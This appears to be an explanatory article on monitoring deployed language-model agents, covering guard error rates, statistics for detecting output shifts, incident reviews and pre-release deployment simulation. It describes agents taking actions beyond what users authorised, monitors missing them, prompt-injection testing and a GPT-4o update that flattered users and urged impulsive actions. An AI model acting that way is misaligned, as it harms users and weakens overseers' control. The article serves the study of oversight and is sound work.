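# Runtime monitoring of deployed language-model agents when their output distribution shifts

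## What a monitor does and what a shift in outputs changes

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools. It runs a command, reads the result, edits a file or sends a message, and repeats until the job ends. Runtime monitoring means checking an agent's outputs while people are using it, and stepping in when something looks wrong. Developers also test agents before release to measure how often the agent fails and how often the monitor misses a failure. These rates describe the system when it was tested. Afterwards, the developer updates the model, users bring new kinds of requests, the tools change, and somebody replaces the model inside the monitor. How much of the earlier evidence still applies is partly a statistical question, and the calculations are simple enough to do by hand.

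The case for monitoring is that little about an agent's behaviour can be settled before release. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) points out that language models are opaque, random in their outputs and continually updated, so formally proving their behaviour in advance is impractical, but what they visibly do can still be checked. Little research examines how long evidence about an agent stays valid. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and counted 105 on behaviour and only 14 on whether validation holds up over time.

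### One run through a guard

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode monitors Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Suppose a user types "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the shared server, writes a pattern that matches some of them and issues a command to delete those. Before the command runs, a second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose, so a persuasive justification cannot sway the check. It first outputs a single token, yes or no, and errs toward blocking. If the result is to block, the model reads the same material again and reasons before it decides. In this case it blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal in place of the command's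 result, with an instruction to find a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the program stops the agent and prompts a person for input.

The trajectory of such a run is the full record of its instructions, model outputs, tool calls, and tool results. The monitor scores the trajectory and determines whether to raise an alarm. The guard is the monitor plus the response an alarm triggers, which here is a block and eventually a call to a person.

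Auto mode's score is either yes or no. Many monitors produce a number, so somebody has to choose a threshold. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate, after each tool call, the probability that the agent would end with a correct answer, and they turned the sequence of estimates into a running score. M_t is the score after step t, with higher values more suspicious, and c is the threshold. The alarm goes off at the first step where M_t exceeds c. If the run ends without an alarm, it passes.

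Three quantities measure how well such a rule works. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable trajectories that the monitor flags at any step. The missed-detection rate is the share of unacceptable trajectories that it never flags. Detection delay is the number of steps between the failure and the alarm. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections and delay but raises the false-alarm rate. On one set of questions, Sadhuka and colleagues tried a loose threshold on the raw scores, which caught 84% of the failing runs and flagged 60% of the good ones. A much stricter threshold caught only 36% of the failing runs and flagged 12% of the good ones. Their own running score, which makes better use of the whole sequence, caught 78% of the failing runs and flagged 31% of the good ones. On a set of mathematics problems, it also stopped the failing runs after an average of 5.5 steps, while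 every other method took at least 6.8.

For auto mode, Anthropic reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls and a missed-detection rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Because 52 cases is a small sample, the 95% interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to about 30%. The 0.4% counts single tool calls, not whole trajectories. If errors were independent, a session of 250 calls would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. What the guard does after flagging a call therefore matters as much as the score. In auto mode, a false alarm makes the agent retry once, but a guard that ended the session each time would be close to unusable on long jobs.

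A monitor's error rate depends on the examples it is tested on. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that auto mode missed 11% of 1,053 dangerous commands that researchers had planted in a study of human reviewers, who missed 86%. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the same product on routine operations work, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Its monitor approved 13 of 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the user had authorised. The monitors in two competing products, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80%. Missing information explains most of these misses. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the tools had returned. When the researchers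 added the missing rule to the request and resubmitted the same actions, the miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%.

### Where a shift comes from

The output distribution of a deployed agent is the set of probabilities with which it produces each possible trajectory. An output distribution shift is any change in those probabilities after release. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists places where drift can enter: the prompts, the model, the document retrieval system, the tools, user feedback, and the refusal policy. Four categories are enough for tracking a guard.

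The inputs can change while everything else stays fixed. Yang and colleagues varied how precisely a request identified its target. When the request named the target outright, Codex proposed no out-of-scope action in any of 32 requests. The share of requests that led to at least one such proposal rose to 44% when the request gave a ticket number instead, 63% when it gave a range of tickets, and 75% when it gave a range without the word "my" to limit it to the user's own things. A customer whose staff gradually moved from the first style of request to the last would see the same software behave very differently.

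The model can change through new weights, new standing instructions or a new sampling setting, and a customer who uses it over the internet may not be told. The agent's tools and environment can also change. This can alter what the agent does, as when a search tool returns different documents, or it can alter only the consequences of the agent's actions. Anthropic gives the example of pushing code to a repository, which is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. If an administrator makes a private repository public, a push that used to be routine becomes a leak, even though the agent runs the same command.

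Last, a change to the monitor itself can change the alarms with no shift in the agent's outputs. Yang and colleagues replaced the model inside Claude Code's monitor with a stronger one from the same company and resubmitted 24 recorded out-of-scope actions. Misses fell from 10 to 1, but false alarms on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to answer all 197 of the requests that reached its second, reasoning stage, and the product treats a missing verdict as a block. Verdicts also vary when the model stays the same. In three passes over the same 24 actions, the original monitor missed 13, 10 and 16.

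### Changed outputs and worse outputs

Most shifts do no harm. An agent that starts writing shorter commit messages has a new output distribution but the same failure rate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) describe a method for detecting only the harmful shifts. They choose a measure of failure and a tolerance in advance, and raise an alarm only when the data show that the failure rate in use exceeds the rate before release by more than the tolerance. They call shifts within the tolerance *benign*. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts items into two well-separated groups. If the larger group shrinks from 70% of the traffic to 30%, the inputs have changed drastically, but the classifier works about as well as before. More recent work, such as *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for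 Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), also defines harm as excessive loss of performance relative to a nominal baseline.

A detector that reacts to any change cannot reliably tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas gave one such detector a slow harmless drift and a slow harmful one, and its readings looked much alike. Their own method requires checking whether each output was a failure for at least some of the traffic, while the general detector can work without those checks. For agents, checking means paying people to read trajectories or using a judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs and makes errors of its own.

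Without such labels, a monitoring team has to guess which easier-to-track measure will reveal a shift. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that a measure that happens to line up with the coming shift detects it fast, while one that does not may have almost no power, and the direction of a future shift is by definition unknown. For example, a count of refusals will detect that an agent has become overly cautious but may never detect that it has begun to delete other people's files.

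### What a test before release supports

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent trajectories before release and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is 0.000998, or about 0.1%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same bound, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

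More trials can lower the upper bound on a failure rate, but never to zero. For some pairs of model and question template, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) records no failures in 100,000 evaluations, which is too few to estimate the rate. If those evaluations had been independent draws, they would have supported an upper bound of 0.003% and no lower.

Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested auto mode against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file for the agent to read. According to Anthropic, none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, this result would put the success rate of such attacks below 0.42%. But they consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If repeats of a scenario mostly turn out alike, the effective number of trials is closer to 72 and the upper bound is closer to 4.1%. The appropriate bound lies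 somewhere between the two. Either figure would apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those 72, which the testers had tuned against an older model, and real attackers are not limited to such attacks.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) include the same restriction in a proposal for regulators. Their certificate bounds a system's failure rate only over a stated domain of inputs, and they concede that its reliability depends on how the tester drew the samples.

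A developer sets a monitor's threshold using calibration data, which are labelled examples collected before release. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples could be shuffled together with those from deployment without changing their joint probabilities. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and it lets the threshold carry over to deployment because a new trajectory's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the calibration scores. Xie argues that deployed language models seldom satisfy this assumption, because prompts arrive over time, users adapt to earlier answers, tools create feedback loops, and updates change the responses. Testing before release also cannot rule out a system whose behaviour changes only afterwards. *Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) shows that if a safe deployment and a harmful one look identical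 before release, any test run at that point must give both the same verdict.

### How far the failure rate can move

If the output distribution does shift, the old bound need not become worthless. It degrades by an amount that depends on the size of the shift, provided one measures size in the right way. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. Call the old distribution P and the new one Q, and let A be the event that a trajectory is a failure. Then Q(A) − P(A) is one of the differences over which the definition takes the largest, so it cannot exceed the distance. Hence

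Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q).

With an old bound of 0.1% and a distance of 0.01 between the old agent and the new one, the new failure rate is at most 1.1%. This is eleven times the old bound, even though the shift is small. The worst case occurs when one in every hundred runs changes from a success to a failure and nothing else changes.

The same argument covers a monitor's false-alarm rate, measured over acceptable trajectories, and its miss rate, measured over unacceptable ones. At a distance of 0.01, a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes at most 6%, which is a small change. The same increase is much larger relative to the probability of a rare event, so the bound most weakens claims about rare events, which are the claims people most want to make about dangerous failures. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns detectors of machine-written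 text, proves the inequality for a calibrated alarm but cautions that the result holds on average over the possible calibration samples. An unlucky sample can produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate is above the advertised one even before the distance is added.

In practice the bound is often much higher than the actual failure rate, because total variation distance counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects safety. If an update makes the agent open half of its runs with a greeting it never used before, the distance is at least 0.5 and the bound on the failure rate is at least 50.1%, even though the greeting is harmless. The bound is tight only when all the added probability falls on failures, as in the contrived example above.

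The distance is also hard to estimate. An agent that takes 20 steps with ten plausible choices at each has 10^20 possible trajectories. Two samples of a thousand runs from the same unchanged agent could easily have no trajectory in common, and a naive comparison would then put the distance at 1, its maximum. Small changes also compound. If each step's probabilities move by at most 0.01 given the same history, the distance over 100 steps can reach 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* states that even for documents, which are simpler than trajectories, a small sample from deployment does not certify the distance without assumptions about the distribution.

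One option is to compare summaries of the trajectories, such as which tools the agent called. Summarising can only shrink the distance, so the bound gets tighter, and it remains valid if the summary still determines whether the run failed. But the smallest such summary records only whether the run failed, and estimating the distance then means measuring the new failure rate directly. The inequality is more useful as a warning about how much a small shift could matter than as a way to compute a new guarantee.

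### Checking again and again

The team therefore has to keep testing for change after release, but each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and the team runs it on 20 independent batches of traffic. The chance of no false alarms is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. If the team tests a new batch every day, it will probably have investigated a false alarm within a month. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) states that any fixed-sample test applied repeatedly to an unending stream will eventually raise a false alarm, even if the model is stable.

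Repeated testing raises the error rate even when each test uses all the data so far rather than a separate batch. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated tosses of a coin with a fixed 60% chance of heads and recomputed a standard confidence bound, with a nominal 10% error rate, as the tosses came in. The error rate stayed within 10% at any single sample size chosen beforehand, but soon exceeded it when the bound was checked continuously. Statisticians have known about this fallacy since the 1940s. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant.

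Dividing the allowed 5% chance of a false alarm among the checks keeps the total within 5%. With twenty checks, each gets 0.25%. If the checks continue indefinitely, the shares must keep shrinking. Under one standard scheme, the hundredth check gets a share of about three in a million, so only a very large change will trigger it.

Ramdas and colleagues describe a better approach, which treats the test as a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each observation against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, so the gambler makes no money on average. Suppose a monitor flagged 5% of runs before release, and the gambler suspects that the rate is now 10%. Each flagged run doubles the gambler's wealth (0.10/0.05), and each unflagged run multiplies it by 0.947 (0.90/0.95). If the rate is still 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 =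 1. If the rate has risen to 10%, wealth tends to grow exponentially.

The gambler's wealth is the standard example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, if nothing has changed, averages at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop. By Ville's inequality, if nothing has changed, the probability that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is at most α. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore raises the alarm when the e-process reaches 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on first reaching 20. Average wealth on stopping is at most 1, because no bet was favourable. If the chance of reaching 20 were above 5%, those cases alone would push the average above 1.

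An anytime-valid test bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm, so one can check the result after every run, then stop early or continue, and the bound still holds. The same kind of test works within a single trajectory, where the observations are steps and the hypothesis being tested is that the run is acceptable.

The drawback is that detection takes time. In the example, if the flag rate rises from 5% to 10%, wealth grows by about 2% per run and reaches 20 after roughly 145 runs. If the rate rises to 20%, the same bets reach 20 in about 31 runs. If it falls, say because the agent has learned to avoid what the monitor flags, a gambler who bets only on increases loses money and raises no alarm. The usual hedge is to split the stake across several guesses about the new rate. A gambler with a tenth of the money on the right guess needs that part to grow 200-fold instead of 20-fold,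 which takes about 255 runs when the flag rate is 10%.

All this assumes that the 5% rate was correct. It came from calibration data, and five flags in 100 runs are quite compatible with a true rate of 8%. If the true rate is 8%, the gambler's wealth tends to grow, and the alarm will eventually go off even if nothing in the system has changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) makes the general point that a model learned from finite data is almost surely slightly wrong, so an alarm that rejects that exact model is almost certainly correct but carries no information. Sadhuka and colleagues had a mild version of this problem because they had to estimate the odds behind their bets. A variant of Ville's rule that allowed 40% false alarms produced 41% on one dataset, and they set their own threshold from labelled runs instead. The other remedy is to bet against a range,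 here the claim that the rate is at most 8%. This restores the guarantee, but detecting a rise to 10% then takes about 1,200 runs instead of 145.

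## Two releases whose changed behaviour users noticed first

An anytime-valid test needs a statistic to bet on, which someone has to choose before the shift occurs. In separate incidents in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each had huge amounts of traffic and plenty of measurements but learned more from users' complaints. OpenAI's incident involved a new version of a model that behaved badly, while Anthropic's involved faults in the servers running its unchanged models.

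### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a new one, finishing by Friday. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists flattery, validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among its behaviours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the public reaction. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

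The cause was in the reinforcement learning stage of training, which makes a model more likely to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals. OpenAI had tested several changes separately, liked each one and combined them in one update. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

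Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks on the new version. The offline evaluations and the A/B test generally looked good. The offline evaluations used fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. In the A/B test, OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were thinking of tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy as the problem. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related matters such as emotional reliance. OpenAI launched the new version on the basis of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later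 said this was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which had just helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would score well because of that fault. The first metric to change therefore probably improved as the model's behaviour got worse, and a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the misleading result.

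A monitor that scored conversations for sycophancy could have caught the change with little traffic, but OpenAI had no judge to do the scoring and had not thought to use one for sycophancy. OpenAI has not published how often the new version was sycophantic, but suppose a judge would have flagged 5% of the old version's conversations and 10% of the new one's. The betting test needs about 145 conversations to detect that increase, and even a small A/B test on ChatGPT should produce far more. The old version was still running alongside the new one, so the baseline would have been up to date.

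How much the testers' unease should have counted depends on how often they feel uneasy about versions that turn out fine, which OpenAI does not report. It had released five major updates of this kind since May 2024. Even if the testers had been content with all five, and all five had gone well, the 95% upper bound on their false-alarm rate would be 45%. With a record that short, the case for listening to them is that holding back an update for a week does little harm compared with giving a bad one to everybody.

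OpenAI largely accepted this. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update properly because it expected the change to be small. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter first account from the same week, also included a plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

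### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to give users the same quality on each. In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. At first these looked like the usual complaints, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults that overlapped in time.

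The earliest fault was a routing error. From 5 August, the system sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read a million tokens at once, and the answers were worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system distributed requests accidentally increased the number misrouted, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's notice of early September, which described the problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests over the month. That is compatible with the later figures, but about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18%, so customers there could have tested carefully and found almost nothing.

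The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have Thai characters in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. According to a company notice that Willison quotes, Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours before Anthropic reversed the change. Sonnet 4 had the fault until 2 September.

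The third bug affected the step that finds the most probable next tokens, from which Claude picks one at random. The servers split this calculation across many chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens highest, and the calculation sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic noticed a case of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it fixed the mismatch itself and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result.

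Anthropic confirmed the third fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. Users then reported signs of it in Claude Opus 3. Anthropic added that model to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, although the 9 September notice had listed the issue as resolved. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

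Before a deployment, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks and a trial on a small group of servers or users. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a syntax error will usually run the code, see the error message and fix it, so a benchmark that grades only the finished program records a pass. The number of steps or retries per task might have changed even though the pass rate did not. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because such changes are routine.

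Afterwards, Anthropic built evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and said it would develop tools to investigate users' reports without weakening their privacy.

### How much traffic it takes to see a partial fault

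Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so any estimate of the traffic needed to detect the drop has to assume its size. Suppose a normal server completes 80% of tasks and a wrong one 60%, and a team wants an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a single test that has a 5% false-alarm rate. The number of graded requests the team needs depends heavily on what it compares.

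| Comparison | Success rates | Graded requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, with 0.8% misrouted, against the known normal rate | 79.84% against 80% | about 390,000 |
| All requests, with 16% misrouted, against the known normal rate | 76.8% against 80% | about 1,000 |
| Requests on wrong servers against requests on normal ones | 60% against 80% | about 65 of each |

The number of requests needed to detect a fault in the average grows with the inverse square of the affected share. A share of 0.8% is 20 times smaller than one of 16%, so it requires about 400 times as many requests. For most of August, an evaluation of ordinary size therefore had no realistic chance of detecting the routing fault in the average, but the same team could have found it in an afternoon by sorting the results by server.

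This also helps explain why users noticed. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that once a conversation reached a wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too. An unlucky user might get a whole session of bad answers while the average barely changed. In effect, users saw traffic already grouped by server. For the same reason, a monitor that looks for an unusual number of very bad sessions should do better than one that averages over single requests.

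The stray characters would have been much easier to detect. Suppose that one response in 100,000 normally contains Thai script for no reason and that the fault raised this to one in 1,000. In 10,000 responses, a team would expect 0.1 such cases before the fault and ten during it. A short program can count them without a judge or anyone reading conversations. Anthropic added a test of this kind only after the incident, but it is hard to blame the company much, because there are so many kinds of odd output it could have counted.

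*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team that began when public complaints rose around the launch of a new model in September 2025, although neither the staff's own use nor the main product metrics showed anything wrong. The team changed its feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the hardware that had served it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. It also looked for links between hourly user retention and the hardware, software version, time of day and other details of each request. Some older hardware did slightly worse on evaluations, a finding the retention data partly supported, and the team removed it. A separate bug had made the model switch languages mid-sentence in less than 0.25% of sessions.

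The investigation found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. Users were connecting more tools, and more of their sessions ran long enough that the agent had to summarise the conversation and start again from the summary, which lowers performance. Codex also had more users, which would produce more complaints even if the product hadn't changed. Complaints can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, but no one knows their false-alarm rate, and their number depends on far more than the quality of the answers.

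### Planned updates and accidental changes

When a company updates a model on purpose, it wants the outputs to change, so only a test for harmful changes is useful, and OpenAI had not listed sycophancy as a harm. Planned updates are otherwise easier to handle, because the company knows when the change happened, has both versions to compare and can restore the old one, as OpenAI did within about five days of starting the rollout.

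When serving changes by accident, by contrast, nobody knows there is anything to compare. But the model's weights and settings are supposed to be the same as the day before, so any real difference in the output probabilities is a fault, and the team need not decide whether it is harmful. General change detectors, though nearly useless for a planned update, therefore work well here. A team can send fixed prompts to each kind of server and compare the output probabilities. Outsiders can also run versions of this test.

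The details of the August faults limit how well such a test would work. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a team sending prompts through the router would need about 370 of them for a 95% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once, and each would need its own session because routing was sticky. Sending prompts directly to each server is better, but it bypasses the router, which was the broken part. The third fault appeared only at certain batch sizes, so a prompt sent to a quiet server might pass while real traffic failed. This is a good reason to test production systems under load, as Anthropic promised to do.

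Faults that produce error messages are easier to detect because software counts the errors automatically. In January 2026, a mismatch in the configuration of Anthropic's servers led the load balancer to overload some of them, which causes servers to return errors. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the total disruption at about two hours, over two incidents. The routing error of August 2025, which load balancing also made worse, lasted a month. The misrouted requests all returned something that looked like an answer.

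### Whether the promised checks worked

Later incidents partly tested both companies' promises. OpenAI had another reward signal with side effects. Its *Where the goblins came from* (2026) begins with complaints in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. Staff checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward happened to give high scores to metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common in its responses as in others. During training, the habit also spread to responses without the personality.

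There was again enough traffic to detect the change. If one response in 10,000 had mentioned goblins before the launch, 200,000 responses would contain about 20 mentions before it and 55 after, a difference large enough to be statistically significant even when testing 50,000 words at once. But a new model changes how often it uses many words, nearly always harmlessly, so "goblin" would have been one entry on a long list, and somebody would still have had to find it odd. When OpenAI began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, employees noticed the goblins immediately, which gives some support for giving hands-on testing more weight. The model had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI fell back on an instruction telling it to avoid mentioning goblins.

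Anthropic received its next round of complaints, about Claude Code, in March 2026. This time, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company could immediately confirm that the servers running the models were unaffected. The report does not credit particular checks, but the quick confirmation is consistent with the evaluations promised in September having worked. The problem was in the product built around the models, and neither the evaluations nor the staff's own use reproduced it at first.

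Again there were three causes. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long pauses were making the program look frozen. Its tests had detected slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users minded the loss more than it had expected, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. When a session had been idle for more than an hour, the program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of test and use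 by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and Anthropic fixed it only on 10 April. Each deletion also prevented the servers from reusing text they had already processed, which Anthropic believes is why people's usage allowances ran out early. The rate of such cache misses among resumed sessions, which can be measured without judging the quality of the agent's work, should have jumped on the day the bug shipped.

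The last change was a line in the system prompt, added on 16 April, that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop on two models with the line included. It removed the line on 20 April. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it means a fall from 70% to 67%, a team would need about 3,000 tasks on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or fewer if it compares results task by task. Someone who tests enough lines on enough evaluations will also find a 3% drop somewhere by chance, though seeing it on both models makes that less likely.

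Outside measurements did little to establish how much Claude Code had declined. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but gives no dates or sample size. The same article cites tests by another firm, Veracode, in which the newest Claude model introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% and 50% for two older ones. Those tests compare different models rather than one product over time, and they hardly show a decline. Nolan also reports that Anthropic at first attributed the complaints to changes it had already announced. That explanation was partly right, which may have made the bug harder to find. The reasoning setting was already causing many complaints, so additional ones caused by the bug would have stood out less.

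Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, with a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. It also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have caught the deletion bug. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about. More of Anthropic's staff will now use the public version of Claude Code. OpenAI's Codex team had made the equivalent change for all OpenAI employees the previous October.

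## Forecasting misbehaviour before release by replaying real conversations

After the incidents of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic promised more tests before release. But such tests can miss a fault if nobody writes or chooses prompts that reveal it, as happened with sycophancy. OpenAI has since tried giving a new model the conversations that people had with the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses the new model's replies to forecast how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, then compares the forecasts with what happened. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account from June, reports that the company has already used the results in release decisions.

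### From an old conversation to a forecast

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. The team removes identifying details from recent conversations and picks user messages from them at random. It deletes everything after each chosen message, including the old model's reply. The candidate model then receives the remaining conversation and writes its own reply to the chosen message.

Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The team adds any new kinds to its list of categories, writes instructions for a judge on each category, and freezes the instructions. The forecast is the share of replies that the judge flags, such as 12 per 100,000. After the release, the team runs the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. Because the instructions are frozen, a change of judge cannot explain a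 difference between the rates.

The replay stops after one reply, so it cannot show how users would respond to the new model or where a long conversation would lead. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. OpenAI could have used a replay to generate the sycophantic GPT-4o's replies in thousands of ordinary conversations before release, but the audit would have caught the problem only if it counted flattery as a fault.

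The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample leaves out business customers, Codex, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't apply to any of these.

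Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasting methods. One was Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI already used, made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The other assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model.

### Forecasts against outcomes

The simulation usually got the direction right when the rate of a behaviour changed a lot. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content that Challenging Prompts also covered became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the five cases that separate the two methods concern extremism, where the challenging prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any model and so could not detect a change. Counting those as failures of the test is reasonable, but without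 them the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, which is weak evidence that one method is better. Across all categories, including those Challenging Prompts does not cover, the simulation got the direction of large changes right 84% of the time.

The forecast rates were also fairly close. OpenAI gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurred 10 times per 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 6.7. Over 60 combinations of category and model, the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates was 0.91. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well. Calculated from the published rates, the correlation for GPT-5.4 was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeated GPT-5.2's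 rates.

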